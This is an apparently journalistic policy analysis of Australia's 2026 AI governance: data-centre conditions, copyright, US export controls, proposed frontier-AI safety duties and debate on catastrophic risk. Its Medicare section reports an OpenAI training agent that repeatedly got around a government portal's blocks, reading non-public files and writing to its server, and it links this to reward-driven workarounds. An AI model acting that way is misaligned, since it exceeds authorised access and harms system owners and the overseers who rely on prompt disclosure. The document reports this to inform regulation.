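Until July 2026 the industry department ran most of the federal government's AI policy. Albanese then moved coordination of that policy to his own department. He also promised laws under which a company could build large data centres and train models in Australia if it brought its own electricity, limited its water use and respected the rights of Australian artists.

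Albanese argued that Australia could set these terms because AI needs land, energy and computing power, but that it had to do so before companies built "whatever they want, wherever they want". His case for acting early is strong, since a government has little leverage over a finished building. His claim that Australia can set the terms is weaker, because companies can also find land and energy in other countries.

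Capital Brief's *Bargaining chips* described the speech, given a week before the Labor Party's national conference, as part sales pitch to investors and part reassurance to artists, but mostly a reply to unions. Those audiences help explain why the first version of the AI Standards dealt much more with jobs, power bills and copyright than with what a model might be able to do.

### What the Office of AI can decide

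The office coordinates work on the standards, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says it also has to "unlock AI training in Australia". Its officials therefore have to both write conditions for AI companies and persuade those companies to come to Australia. A condition that protects the public could count against the office if it drove a developer away.

The Centre and the Institute stayed in the industry department, and the office works with Ayres and Charlton. Other ministers also kept their parts of the policy. The energy minister, for instance, negotiates with the states over electricity, and the attorney-general consults on copyright. Albanese announced no power for the office to overrule any of them. If the attorney-general wanted stricter copyright rules than a developer would accept, the office could bring the dispute to the prime minister, but he and his cabinet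 would have to settle it.

Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Clayton Utz, shared Fraser's doubts about the office's role. They wrote in *From Principles to Power Points* that the government had not specified whether the office would coordinate, set standards or enforce them, or what the penalties would be.

### From expectations to a promised law

The July conditions grew out of a voluntary document, the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), which in March asked companies to serve the national interest, support the energy transition, save water, train Australian workers and contribute to local research. Pinsent Masons' *Australian government unveils prioritised support for 'national interest' data centres* confirms that the expectations created no new legal obligations. A company that ignored them risked only lower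 priority from federal regulators, who would favour the proposals that matched them best.

In July Albanese promised to make such conditions mandatory. Large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs, use less power when the grid was under strain and use water efficiently. They would also have to be "net-generators", putting at least as much energy into the grid as they took out.

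The energy condition then changed several times.

| 2026 | Energy condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March | Secure new clean generation or storage to offset demand | Voluntary |
| July | Underwrite new supply, including renewable generation and backup | Promised law |
| August | Meet "consistent mandatory standards"; no mention of renewables | Agreement with the states |
| September | Bring forward enough new renewable generation to offset all demand | Proposal for consultation |

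Queensland and the Northern Territory caused the change in August by refusing to agree to a renewables requirement, and Albanese spoke of a more "flexible" approach after National Cabinet met on 26 August (InDaily Queensland, *States win data centre renewables power play*, 2026). He still wanted national rules so that investors would not face "eight different systems" (Michael West Media, *PM backs down on renewables mandate for data centres*, 2026).

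The two governments' victory looked smaller a month later. Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026) reports that the September paper again proposed that large data centres offset all their demand with new renewable generation. The data centres could use batteries, pumped hydro or natural gas as backup, according to International Business Times Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Queensland and the Northern Territory may therefore have kept gas as a backup option but not avoided the renewables requirement. Submissions closed on 9 October, and ministers still aim for a bill in early 2027.

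The September paper would exempt data centres with a grid connection below 30 megawatts (MW) and set baseline requirements, not yet decided, for those between 30 and 100 MW. The full conditions would apply to centres above 100 MW and to companies whose centres total 150 MW. The combined threshold would stop a developer from avoiding the conditions by building two 80 MW centres instead of one 160 MW centre.

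### What a developer would gain and accept

If an American AI company built a 200 MW data centre in Victoria to train its models, the centre would use about 1.75 million megawatt-hours a year at full power. A solar farm's average output is perhaps a quarter of its output in full sun, so offsetting that demand would take about 800 MW of solar panels. The centre would still need power at night, which is why the government also wants the company to pay for backup.

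Cutting power use at peak times might be less disruptive for this company than for a bank, because a developer can save its progress and pause a training run for a few hours, while a bank has to keep processing its customers' payments. The company would also have to consult residents, contribute to training workers, pay for any extra water pipes and report AI incidents to the Australian authorities. Under the March document, it would be expected to offer Australian researchers and small companies computing time on favourable terms.

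In return, Albanese promised clearer rules, faster approvals and a simpler way to prove compliance. These benefits are still mostly promises, although the obligations the company would have to accept are already fairly specific. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) describes the current approval routes as fragmented across jurisdictions. But National Cabinet left planning decisions with the states, so the company would still need Victoria's approval as well as meeting the federal standards.

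Faster approval would not remove every obstacle either. The Straits Times' *Australian energy officials warned of data centre risk* reports that NEXTDC, which is planning a campus with OpenAI in Sydney, put development plans on hold in October after protests delayed the power supply to one of its Melbourne projects. Conditions that protect residents from higher power bills could reduce such opposition and so help the developer too.

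How much Australia would gain is also uncertain. w.media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026) cites industry-commissioned research that expects 3.9 gigawatts of data centres to support 23,040 ongoing jobs by 2030. At that rate, a 200 MW centre would support almost 1,200. However, Tim Toohey, an economist at the fund manager Yarra Capital, estimates that more than 80% of the cost of a typical AI data centre could go overseas to pay for imports.

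The Joint Committee wants a licence to enforce the infrastructure standards. Piper Alderman notes that the committee's final report leaves open who would need one, who would issue it and how it would fit with planning approval. If the regulator could suspend a licence, it could act when the owner of an operating data centre stopped meeting the conditions. But a licence that only repeated Victoria's earlier checks would add paperwork to a policy that ministers promoted as a way to speed up approvals.

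### The dispute over copyright

Albanese said in July that no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI unless the artist has control, including over the price. The government still ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, as it had in April, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026).

In October Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents that seemed to suggest the opposite. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* describes two options. Under the first, a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material whose owner had not digitally protected it. Under the second, the developer would sign deals with organisations such as collecting societies, which could also license the work of creators who were not members. Under either option, creators who objected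 would have to digitally protect their work.

Under either option, a developer could probably use the songs of a songwriter who belongs to no such organisation and has never heard of the scheme. She could refuse, but her silence would count as consent, which is much less control than Albanese promised. Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The government said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

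Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia until the copyright barriers were removed. Dean Ormston of the music licensing body APRA AMCOS replied that developers could negotiate a price. Both were bargaining, so neither statement shows what OpenAI would finally accept. Australia's position is weaker because a developer can train a model in a country with looser rules and then sell it to Australians. A strict Australian rule may therefore protect copyright in principle without earning songwriters any money.

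The Joint Committee recommended a mechanism to pay creators, with strong penalties for companies that broke the rules, but did not expressly recommend that developers ask permission first. Pocock dissented and wants developers to ask permission and Parliament to leave copyright law unchanged for three years while the authorities enforce it.

### Two and a half weeks without Fable 5

Albanese warned that a country that always depends on others will always be vulnerable. As an example, the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* said on the day of his speech that Australian researchers and companies had lost access to the world's most advanced models in June, when the United States restricted them to its own nationals.

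The loss was real but short, and it affected other countries too. On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models would come under export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all its customers, including Americans.

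The American government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, but Anthropic considered the problem narrow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. On 30 June, according to Fortune, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide. Australians had therefore been without the model for about two and a half weeks, and had regained access two weeks before the academy made its statement.

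Most users could probably manage for that long with an older model. The greater concern is that Washington cut off a close ally with a single letter and no warning, and could do so again for longer. An Australian hospital that had built its patient records system around one model would then have to replace the model quickly or go back to doing the work by hand.

More data centres in Australia would not solve this problem. The June order applied to locations outside the United States, so it would have covered an American model running in Sydney. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* argues that a developer with a substantial presence in Australia would have stronger reasons to consider Australian policy and work with the Institute. That may be true where the developer is free to choose, but it would still have to obey orders from its own government.

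The Joint Committee's support for adapting published models would help more, because nobody overseas can switch off a copy that an Australian university has already downloaded. However, such models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones.

### The academy's levy

In its submission on the September paper, the Australian Academy of Science argued that hosting data centres does not by itself give a country the ability to develop AI. It wants the government to invest at least $200 million a year for ten years in public high-performance computing.

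The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies, large cloud providers and data-centre operators to fund public computing and expertise that government, researchers and businesses could use. Raising $200 million a year would require $8 billion of taxable annual revenue. That may be realistic if the levy covered everything the big cloud providers sell in Australia, but much less so if it covered only their AI services.

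A levy on revenue is harder to avoid than a tax on profits, which a multinational can often shift to another country. But a new data centre would have to pay even while it was losing money. The levy could also charge the same activity twice, once when an AI company sells its service and again when a data centre collects rent from that company.

The Joint Committee asked the government to consider ways to share the gains from AI more widely, but it did not endorse the levy or any other specific way to raise the money.

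### Did the first version deal with dangerous models?

The July media release listed safety among the requirements that companies would have to meet, but did not define it. In his speech, Albanese mentioned extremists and hostile states that use AI for propaganda, and left national security to the ministers already working on it. He proposed no tests for dangerous abilities and no power to delay a model's release, and he did not revive the 2024 guardrails for high-risk uses.

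The September paper went a little further by proposing minimum security and safety expectations for developers authorised to do large-scale training in Australia. Developers might, for example, have to report an AI system that took unauthorised actions during a training run. This was a useful idea, but a company that trained a model in Texas and sold it to Australian hospitals would have had no such duty. And as long as the copyright dispute discouraged companies from training in Australia, the expectations would have covered few models, if any.

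The size limits for data centres would also be a poor test of danger if the government reused them to regulate AI training. A 25 MW centre, small enough to fall outside the infrastructure standards, could power more than 16,000 AI chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. If each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the centre would need less than three weeks to reach 10^25 calculations, the lower of the two training thresholds that the industry department considered in 2024.

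The academy suggested a wider rule that would require incident reporting whenever anyone trains or tests high-risk AI agents in Australia or on computers located there. This would include overseas companies that rent Australian computers. Andrew Gee, an independent member of Parliament, wanted much stronger controls. According to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026), the bill he introduced on 7 September would require certain advanced systems to have a shutdown mechanism and pause the construction of new AI data centres until Parliament had put safeguards in place. The shutdown rule addresses dangerous models directly, but the construction pause would not affect models that companies train and run overseas. Parliament had not scheduled the bill for further debate when the newspaper reported on it.

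Ministers did not propose until November that safety duties should apply to frontier AI companies that operate in Australia, not just to those that train models there.

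## The Medicare portal incident and the proposed rules for frontier AI companies

In September 2026 the federal government learned that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government website in June. By 10 November ministers had promised a regulator that could penalise frontier AI companies. The incident seems to have done little direct harm, but it mattered because OpenAI took weeks to notice what its model had done and then had no clear legal duty to tell anyone.

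### Three months between the access and the warning

On 18 June a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, was researching public spending on medicines when it reached the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the model got around blocks on the site and accessed both public and non-public files. A German news agency report, Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, adds that the portal blocked the model several times, but the model was eventually able to read files and write data to the internal server. The model accessed three government websites in total, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

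*أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, reports that OpenAI said the unauthorised access was not deliberate. An agent can break in without being told to. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and an agent that has learned to work around a broken link may try to get around a locked page in the same way. This could explain what happened in June, but it has not been established.

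Albanese said that the agent obtained no personal details. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the data was aggregated and had since become public. Aggregated data might give the number of scans in a region but not the patients' names. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The term "Medicare hack" therefore probably overstates the loss. But these assurances come from the company and the government, which both have reasons to play the incident down, and the government has not published its full review. The agent's ability to write to the server is also worrying, although nobody has reported that it altered the statistics.

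OpenAI noticed the access only in August and told the government in September. Its message went to a generic email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The daily checks would have added no more than about a day to the delay. OpenAI had taken between six and eleven weeks to notice the access, depending on when in August it did so, and at least another week to report it. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, a week before the formal notice arrived. OpenAI later apologised for both the incident and its response, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, a Ukrainian outlet's summary of an ABC News report.

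Australian law generally requires the victim of a break-in to report it. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must report serious breaches of it, and critical infrastructure law requires the operator of an asset to report attacks on it. Neither law requires an AI developer to report that its agent has got into someone else's system. According to Okaz, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents.

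The charity Good Ancestors proposed AI incident reporting in April 2026, two months before the agent reached the portal. The incident made the idea more urgent, but the government could have considered it earlier.

### The Joint Committee's letter

The Joint Committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October and released the letter the next day. On frontier AI and security, UA.News reports, it asked the government to:

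- arrange independent safety audits of leading AI companies by experts with access to the companies' systems
- require developers that deploy frontier models and agents in Australia to track incidents and report them promptly, with clear deadlines
- give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new models as a condition of training frontier models in Australia
- immediately review the protection of government data, especially sensitive and national security data
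- monitor the risk that people will use AI to develop biological weapons

Most of the list could be a response to the June incident, but the last item concerns a much larger danger than stolen statistics. A developer could avoid the condition on early access by training its models outside Australia. The government hopes that local training will give Australian authorities more "access and influence", as Information Age puts it. The condition would give them a right to early access, but it would also give developers another reason not to train their models in Australia.

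The letter quickly led to a dispute about the committee's independence. Pocock, a member of the committee, said the prime minister's office had checked and marked up a copy before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw the marked copy, in which a senior adviser made several suggestions and wrote "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Pocock feared the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" instead of providing real scrutiny. Its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, insisted it was working independently.

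The marked copy is good evidence that the prime minister's office saw the advice before officially receiving it, but it does not show that the adviser changed anything. Duniam belongs to the opposition and had little reason to sign a letter written for the government's benefit. Briskey said the committee had reached consensus on the text, although some members disagreed with the overall approach.

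The complaint matters more because ministers later used the letter to support their plan. In November they described the plan as "aligned" with the committee's recommendations, and Piper Alderman confirms that each of the six duties they announced reflects one of those recommendations. That agreement would be stronger support for the plan if nobody in the prime minister's office had commented on the advice first.

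### The Rapid Review and the criminal law

Several federal agencies investigated the incident in a Rapid Review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and said it had begun to carry them out. It did not publish the full report, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age.

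The government accepted the recommendations, but several commit it only to considering or exploring a measure. One is to consider making it mandatory to report misaligned behaviour, and cyber incidents caused by agents, within set time limits. Another is to explore legal protection for companies that disclose incidents, near misses and weaknesses. Ministers went further on reporting and promised to make it compulsory.

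They have so far promised only to examine the options for criminal law. One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Another is a new "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. HeadTopics reported that the government had accepted the creation of this offence, but Information Age and EconoTimes describe it as a possibility to consider. The Attorney-General's Department and Home Affairs will work on the options with the Australian Federal Police.

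The offence would address a difficulty with the existing federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. If the agent acted without instructions, there may have been no such person at OpenAI in June. Burke said that a company should never be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty of failing to prevent a bribe unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to stop one. Under an AI version, a court would examine what the company did to control its model, rather than what someone there knew about a particular break-in. The court would still have to decide what steps were reasonable, and few industry norms exist yet for agents in training.

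Several Australian AI experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. The police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. The lack of an investigation does not settle it either, because the government could have reported a crime and apparently did not. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

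Marles said the review showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". That is hard to accept without the full report, since an agent with an ordinary research task got past the protections on at least one site. Several other government websites went offline in October for urgent repairs after overseas researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language. Marles may be right about the systems that hold the most sensitive information, but the 18 recommendations alone do not prove it.

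### What the six duties would ask of a company

The government announced the six duties and the regulator on the same day as the review's recommendations. The duties would become part of the AI Standards and apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The Institute would supply the technical expertise, and the regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The government did not release a draft bill with the announcement, so it is still partly unclear what each duty would require in practice.

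The first duty is to maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment. A company might have to protect a model's files from theft, limit the websites that an agent can reach during training and keep records of what it does there. "All stages" is important because the June agent was still a prototype, so a rule that applied only from a model's release would not have covered it.

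A company would also have to identify and manage serious risks from its models. For example, it might test whether a new model could help someone make a virus or attack a power station, then strengthen the safeguards before release. The government has not said which risks count as serious or how much risk would be too much. As announced, the duties do not expressly allow the regulator to stop a release, so a company might be able to release a model if it judged its own safeguards adequate.

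Independent evaluation would give outsiders a right to test companies' models, which they now have to ask permission to do. Its usefulness would depend on whether a company had to provide an unreleased model with the safeguards switched off or only its public chatbot.

The fourth duty, to notify the Australian government of incidents "rapidly", responds most directly to what happened in June. Piper Alderman expects that companies would have to report more than ordinary data breaches, given what the Rapid Review recommended.

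Companies would also have to maintain and publish safety and security frameworks. These usually explain which dangers a company tests for, what results would worry it and how it would respond. Leading developers already publish them voluntarily, so this duty may be the easiest for them to meet. Its value would depend on whether the regulator could penalise a company for ignoring its own framework, since otherwise a company's safest course would be to publish a vague one.

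Finally, companies would have to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changed. The government could revise the technical requirements without a new Act, which answers Charlton's earlier objection that rules on AI would be out of date within a year. However, a company entering the Australian market could not know what it would have to do two years later.

The six duties are in some ways a return to the 2024 guardrails, but the new plan places no duties on organisations that use AI in high-risk settings. The hospital that sorts referrals and the freight company that uses a hiring tool would have no new obligations, though both might benefit from better information about the models they depend on.

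Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space". That may be fair for incidents like June's, but the European Union has had similar duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. These include evaluation, security and the reporting of serious incidents. If the two sets of rules matched, a company that already complies in Europe would have much less new work in Australia. The Australian government has not published an estimate of compliance costs.

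### What the Joint Committee added in its final report

The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, makes 46 recommendations. Those on frontier AI mostly support the government's plan and make parts of it more specific. According to Piper Alderman, the committee wants a "proportionate, risk-based framework" with penalties, under which companies would actively monitor risks, meet clear deadlines for reporting incidents and undergo independent evaluation and audits.

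The committee's most demanding idea is to put evaluators inside the companies, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. They might see tests that went badly, warnings from engineers and training logs, while a visiting tester sees only the model that the company has prepared. An embedded evaluator could have asked OpenAI in July why an agent had been writing to an Australian government server, if she knew where to look. But she might become reluctant to criticise people she worked with every day, so she would need an employer and a career outside the company.

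The committee suggests that companies that train their models overseas could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. This is more realistic than sending Australians to every laboratory, especially on the Institute's present budget. The committee wants the government to increase that budget. But Australia would depend on evaluators who answer to other governments. The rules would have to specify what those evaluators must share with the Institute, and whether a company has met its duty under Australian rules if another country keeps the results secret.

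Another recommendation would limit how regulators can use a company's report. Since 2024, Australia has had "limited use" protections for organisations that give certain agencies information about cyberattacks. Authorities can use the information to help them respond, but regulators generally cannot use it to punish the organisation. In October the committee proposed wider protection for frontier companies that voluntarily disclose unauthorised activity. Its final report would extend the protection to information that companies must provide. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

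Protection of this kind makes more sense for voluntary reports, which a company might otherwise not make at all. It could also make compulsory reports fuller and faster, because an engineer who expects a fine may write as little as the law allows. However, most of the evidence of what went wrong in a training run is in the developer's own records, often overseas. If the regulator could not use the company's report and could not get the records, it would be free to investigate independently but would have little evidence. One solution would be to protect the report but give the regulator a separate power to demand the training logs.

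The government had also accepted the Rapid Review's recommendation to explore such protections, but its announcement of the six duties did not mention them.

After public interest in the incident fades, the standing committee on AI that the report recommends could check whether the government has carried out the Rapid Review's recommendations. It could also hear evidence in private, which would suit material the government will not publish.

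Pocock dissented. Piper Alderman describes only his argument on copyright, but the dissent has almost 300 numbered paragraphs and presumably covers other subjects. He had accused the government of influencing the letter, and the dissent let him formally put a different view to Parliament.

The government does not appear to have published a draft bill or a response to the final report by early December. It was slow to respond to the Senate's 2024 report, but this time the bill promised for early 2027 could serve as much of the response. Information Age reported that further details of the AI Standards were due before the end of 2026. Ministers could still use the committee's recommendations to fill in the details of their own plan.

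### The June incident under the proposed rules

Suppose the six duties had been in force in June 2026 and had required companies to report an incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The government has not chosen a deadline, so this example borrows one from critical infrastructure law, which gives operators 12 hours to report a cyberattack with a significant impact and 72 hours to report a less serious one.

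| Time | What happened | What could have been different |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets around the blocks and reaches non-public files | OpenAI's security controls might have stopped the agent or raised an alarm |
| June to August | OpenAI does not notice | A duty to monitor training might have led it to notice sooner |
| August | OpenAI discovers the access | The 72 hours begin |
| September | OpenAI emails a general inbox | The government would already have a report, or OpenAI would be in breach |
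| November | The government announces new rules; OpenAI faces no penalty | The regulator could be investigating the late report and any weak controls |

The deadline alone would have brought the warning forward to August, or to the first few days of September if OpenAI discovered the incident at the end of August. It would not have produced a warning in June, because OpenAI did not yet know about the incident. A strict deadline could also discourage a company from looking for incidents unless the company had a duty to monitor its agents. The committee's call for active risk monitoring is therefore as important as its call for deadlines.

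OpenAI would have had to report what the agent accessed, how it got past the blocks and whether it had changed anything on the server. If the law defined an incident by the damage done, OpenAI might not have had to report any of this, because Albanese called the direct implications "minor". A definition based on behaviour, such as a model getting around access controls without authorisation, would clearly have covered the June incident. It could also produce many trivial reports, for example when an agent guesses the address of a hidden page, so companies might report small cases together every month and serious ones immediately.

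The announcement says only that companies would notify "the Australian Government". Albanese said the AI Standards would set a proper way to do so, according to HeadTopics. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, needs the report first because it can fix the weakness. The regulator also needs it to enforce the law, and the Institute needs it to understand the model. A single contact point staffed around the clock could pass the report to all three.

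To explain the urgency, Burke said that AI had cut the time between finding a software weakness and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, 72 hours is too long to wait before warning the owner of an exposed website, though it may be reasonable for a full explanation. The law could require a short warning within hours and a detailed report later.

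The penalties are the least certain part of the proposal. The government has not set an amount, and Piper Alderman notes that it has not said whether directors or senior officers could be personally liable. Under the proposed rules, OpenAI could have faced a penalty for reporting late, and perhaps a separate one if its security controls were inadequate. Reporting on time would probably have given it some protection from penalties. The proposed criminal offence would have been hard to apply to the June incident, because prosecutors would have had to show that reading aggregated statistics was harmful conduct.

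The government does not plan to apply the rules retroactively, and HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. So far, the company has apologized and faced questions from members of Parliament, and the new law will apply to its competitors as well.

### Which companies and models would count

The government defines frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". That description is workable for a speech but not for a law with large penalties. Read literally, it also means that a model could leave the frontier when a competitor released a better one, even though it would be just as able to help a criminal as before. A law could avoid this by continuing to cover a model that had qualified until the regulator was satisfied that it no longer posed a serious risk.

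Piper Alderman lists three tests that the government could use:

- **Computing power.** A company can calculate this before training ends, so it would know early that the duties applied. But a smaller model with good training data can be more dangerous than a larger one, and any fixed number will date.
- **Capability.** This comes closest to the danger itself. However, someone has to test a model before knowing whether the law requires the company to have it tested.
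- **Revenue.** This is easy to check and spares small companies, but it would miss a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything.

A combination could work better. For instance, a company could come under the rules once it passes a computing threshold, and the regulator could add or remove companies after assessing what their models can do.

The law also has to specify whether its duties apply to everything a company develops or only to the models it offers in Australia. The June agent was a prototype that OpenAI had not released anywhere. The announcement refers to companies that wish to operate in Australia, which includes OpenAI because it sells ChatGPT to Australians. Duties covering everything such a company develops would therefore apply to the prototype. If industry lawyers succeed in limiting the duties to products sold in Australia, the law would not cover unreleased prototypes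 and could miss the kind of incident that prompted it.

Even the wider version would have gaps. A laboratory with no Australian customers could release an agent onto the internet, where it could reach the same portal. The laboratory would not be operating in Australia in any ordinary sense, and an Australian regulator would have trouble collecting a fine from it. The same is true of a developer that publishes a model for free download and has no office or income in the country. Parliament could apply the reporting duty to any developer whose system affects an Australian computer, but enforcing the duty would require help from foreign governments.

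### What the companies want, and whether the inquiry favoured them

According to Okaz, OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. That is easier to say after an embarrassing incident, and reporting threatens them less than outside access to their models would. But their support may also be sincere, because a company that discloses an incident now looks worse than one that hides it, and a duty on all companies would reduce that disadvantage.

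Independent evaluation is likely to cause more argument. Piper Alderman points out that developers have legitimate reasons to protect unreleased models and commercially sensitive information. A leak could also be dangerous, because a stolen model would have none of the company's safeguards. These are good reasons to vet evaluators and have them work on the company's secure computers, but weaker reasons to refuse them access, since a frontier company's employees already handle the same models and secrets every day.

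The Australian Computer Society wants clear skill requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its members could gain from formal qualifications in the field, but its concern is reasonable. An evaluator who misses a dangerous ability may give the public false confidence, and one who misunderstands a test could damage a company for no reason.

Some critics thought the Joint Committee had been too friendly to the companies. Darcie Newland, of the Working with Women Alliance, wrote in The Point, a website run by the Australia Institute think tank, that members of Parliament had given AI companies "free rein to advertise" at a hearing. She contrasted this with the government's campaign for a digital duty of care, in which ministers said technology companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

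The final report gives her some support. The committee wants to give AI companies the certainty they need to train models in Australia, and it does not expressly require them to ask permission before using copyright works. But its safety recommendations, which include evaluators in companies' offices, deadlines and penalties, would be unwelcome to a company that wanted to be left alone. OpenAI also had to answer questions about the Medicare incident at a hearing. Like the government, the committee seems to have wanted both the companies' investment and more control over them.

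Newland's larger complaint was that the debate concentrates on machines that might one day escape control and neglects people AI already harms. Her examples were faked sexual images that abusers use to humiliate or coerce women, synthetic images of child abuse, and discrimination in jobs, housing, finance and health care. She wrote on 14 October, before the final report, which includes recommendations on workplace monitoring, labels for AI-generated content and chatbots that offer mental health support. Parliament also passed the digital duty of care in November, so the government has not ignored present harms while working on frontier AI.

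She is right that the six duties would do little for most of these people. A woman's former partner may make a fake image of her with a small, freely available program that no one would call frontier AI. She needs a service that removes the image quickly and police who take her complaint seriously, neither of which evaluators at OpenAI could provide.

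## The case for giving catastrophic risk equal priority

While Newland thinks frontier AI takes up too much of the debate, other Australian researchers and campaigners have argued since 2023 that governments neglect its worst dangers. Their arguments point towards giving work on catastrophic risk the same priority as adoption policy in money, staff, ministerial attention or legal force, though they don't explicitly ask for parity in any of their main letters or submissions.

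### What the campaigners asked for

In July 2023, a new campaign called Australians for AI Safety published an open letter to Ed Husic, then the industry minister. The campaign's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* accused him of dismissing the possibility of catastrophic harm as "darkly negative". The signatories wanted him to recognise the risk, work with other countries on it and support safety research. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) lists one more request, to address "uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside other known risks". This was the closest the letter came to asking for equal priority, but a government can address a risk alongside others and still give it far less funding. Greg Sadler, the campaign's spokesperson, said the signatories wanted AI safety to be "part of the mix, not ignored".

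Sadler also runs Good Ancestors, the charity that coordinated the campaign. In its 2023 submission, *Safe and Responsible AI*, the charity said it feared the government might be disregarding catastrophic risk "in pursuit of economic benefit". The submission also covered misinformation and biased algorithms, and proposed an Australian laboratory to assess AI models and build safe ones.

By 2024 the campaign was focusing on an AI safety institute. More than 40 experts called for one in a joint submission to the Senate inquiry, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*. Lee Hickin, then at Microsoft and later the Centre's director, supported them, telling senators there was "not just a need, but a value" in having Australia represented among the world's institutes.

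Before the 2025 election, the campaign organised the March open letter that asked for an institute and an AI Act. It also launched a scorecard so that voters could compare the parties' positions, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) reports that hundreds of people signed the letter and that Tim Ayres received it on 14 May, his first day as industry minister.

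The campaigners also did not ask for equal funding. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) proposed $8 million to $50 million a year for an institute, and the Institute's average of $7.5 million a year is just below that range. Others compared the effort with the danger. Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher, wanted "proportionate controls" on catastrophic risks, according to EIN Presswire's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (2025). Hunter Jay, who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, wrote in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the Institute's budget did not seem proportionate to the risks.

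After the National AI Plan came out, one expert went further, calling in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* for safety to be "elevated from a lower-order action to a top priority". That could mean ranking safety above adoption, or only above most other priorities.

A British parliamentary committee has come closer to asking for equal priority. In November 2026 it argued that safeguards must keep pace with adoption, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, but it was comparing their speed, not their budgets.

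### The argument step by step

Put together from what these people have written, the argument for equal priority goes like this:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI could do vast harm.
2. The chance of one is not negligible.
3. Australia can reduce that chance or limit the damage.
4. Companies and adoption programs will not do enough by themselves.
5. The government should therefore give this work the same standing as adoption.

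Few people dispute that the harm from AI could be vast. Jay gives the example of someone using AI to make a pathogen more infectious and more deadly, causing a pandemic significantly worse than COVID-19. He also fears that AI systems could evade human control within two to five years. A reader who finds loss of control far-fetched can still accept that the harm could be vast, because such a pandemic would require only a malicious person with a capable tool.

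### How likely is a catastrophe?

The best public summary of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Charlton said the report had found early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness in frontier models, and that risks once considered theoretical were appearing in the evidence. Some AI researchers and company leaders consider loss of control a serious possibility, perhaps ending in human extinction, while others consider it implausible, according to a Good Ancestors email that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law. The two groups make different assumptions about what future systems will be able to do and how people will use them.

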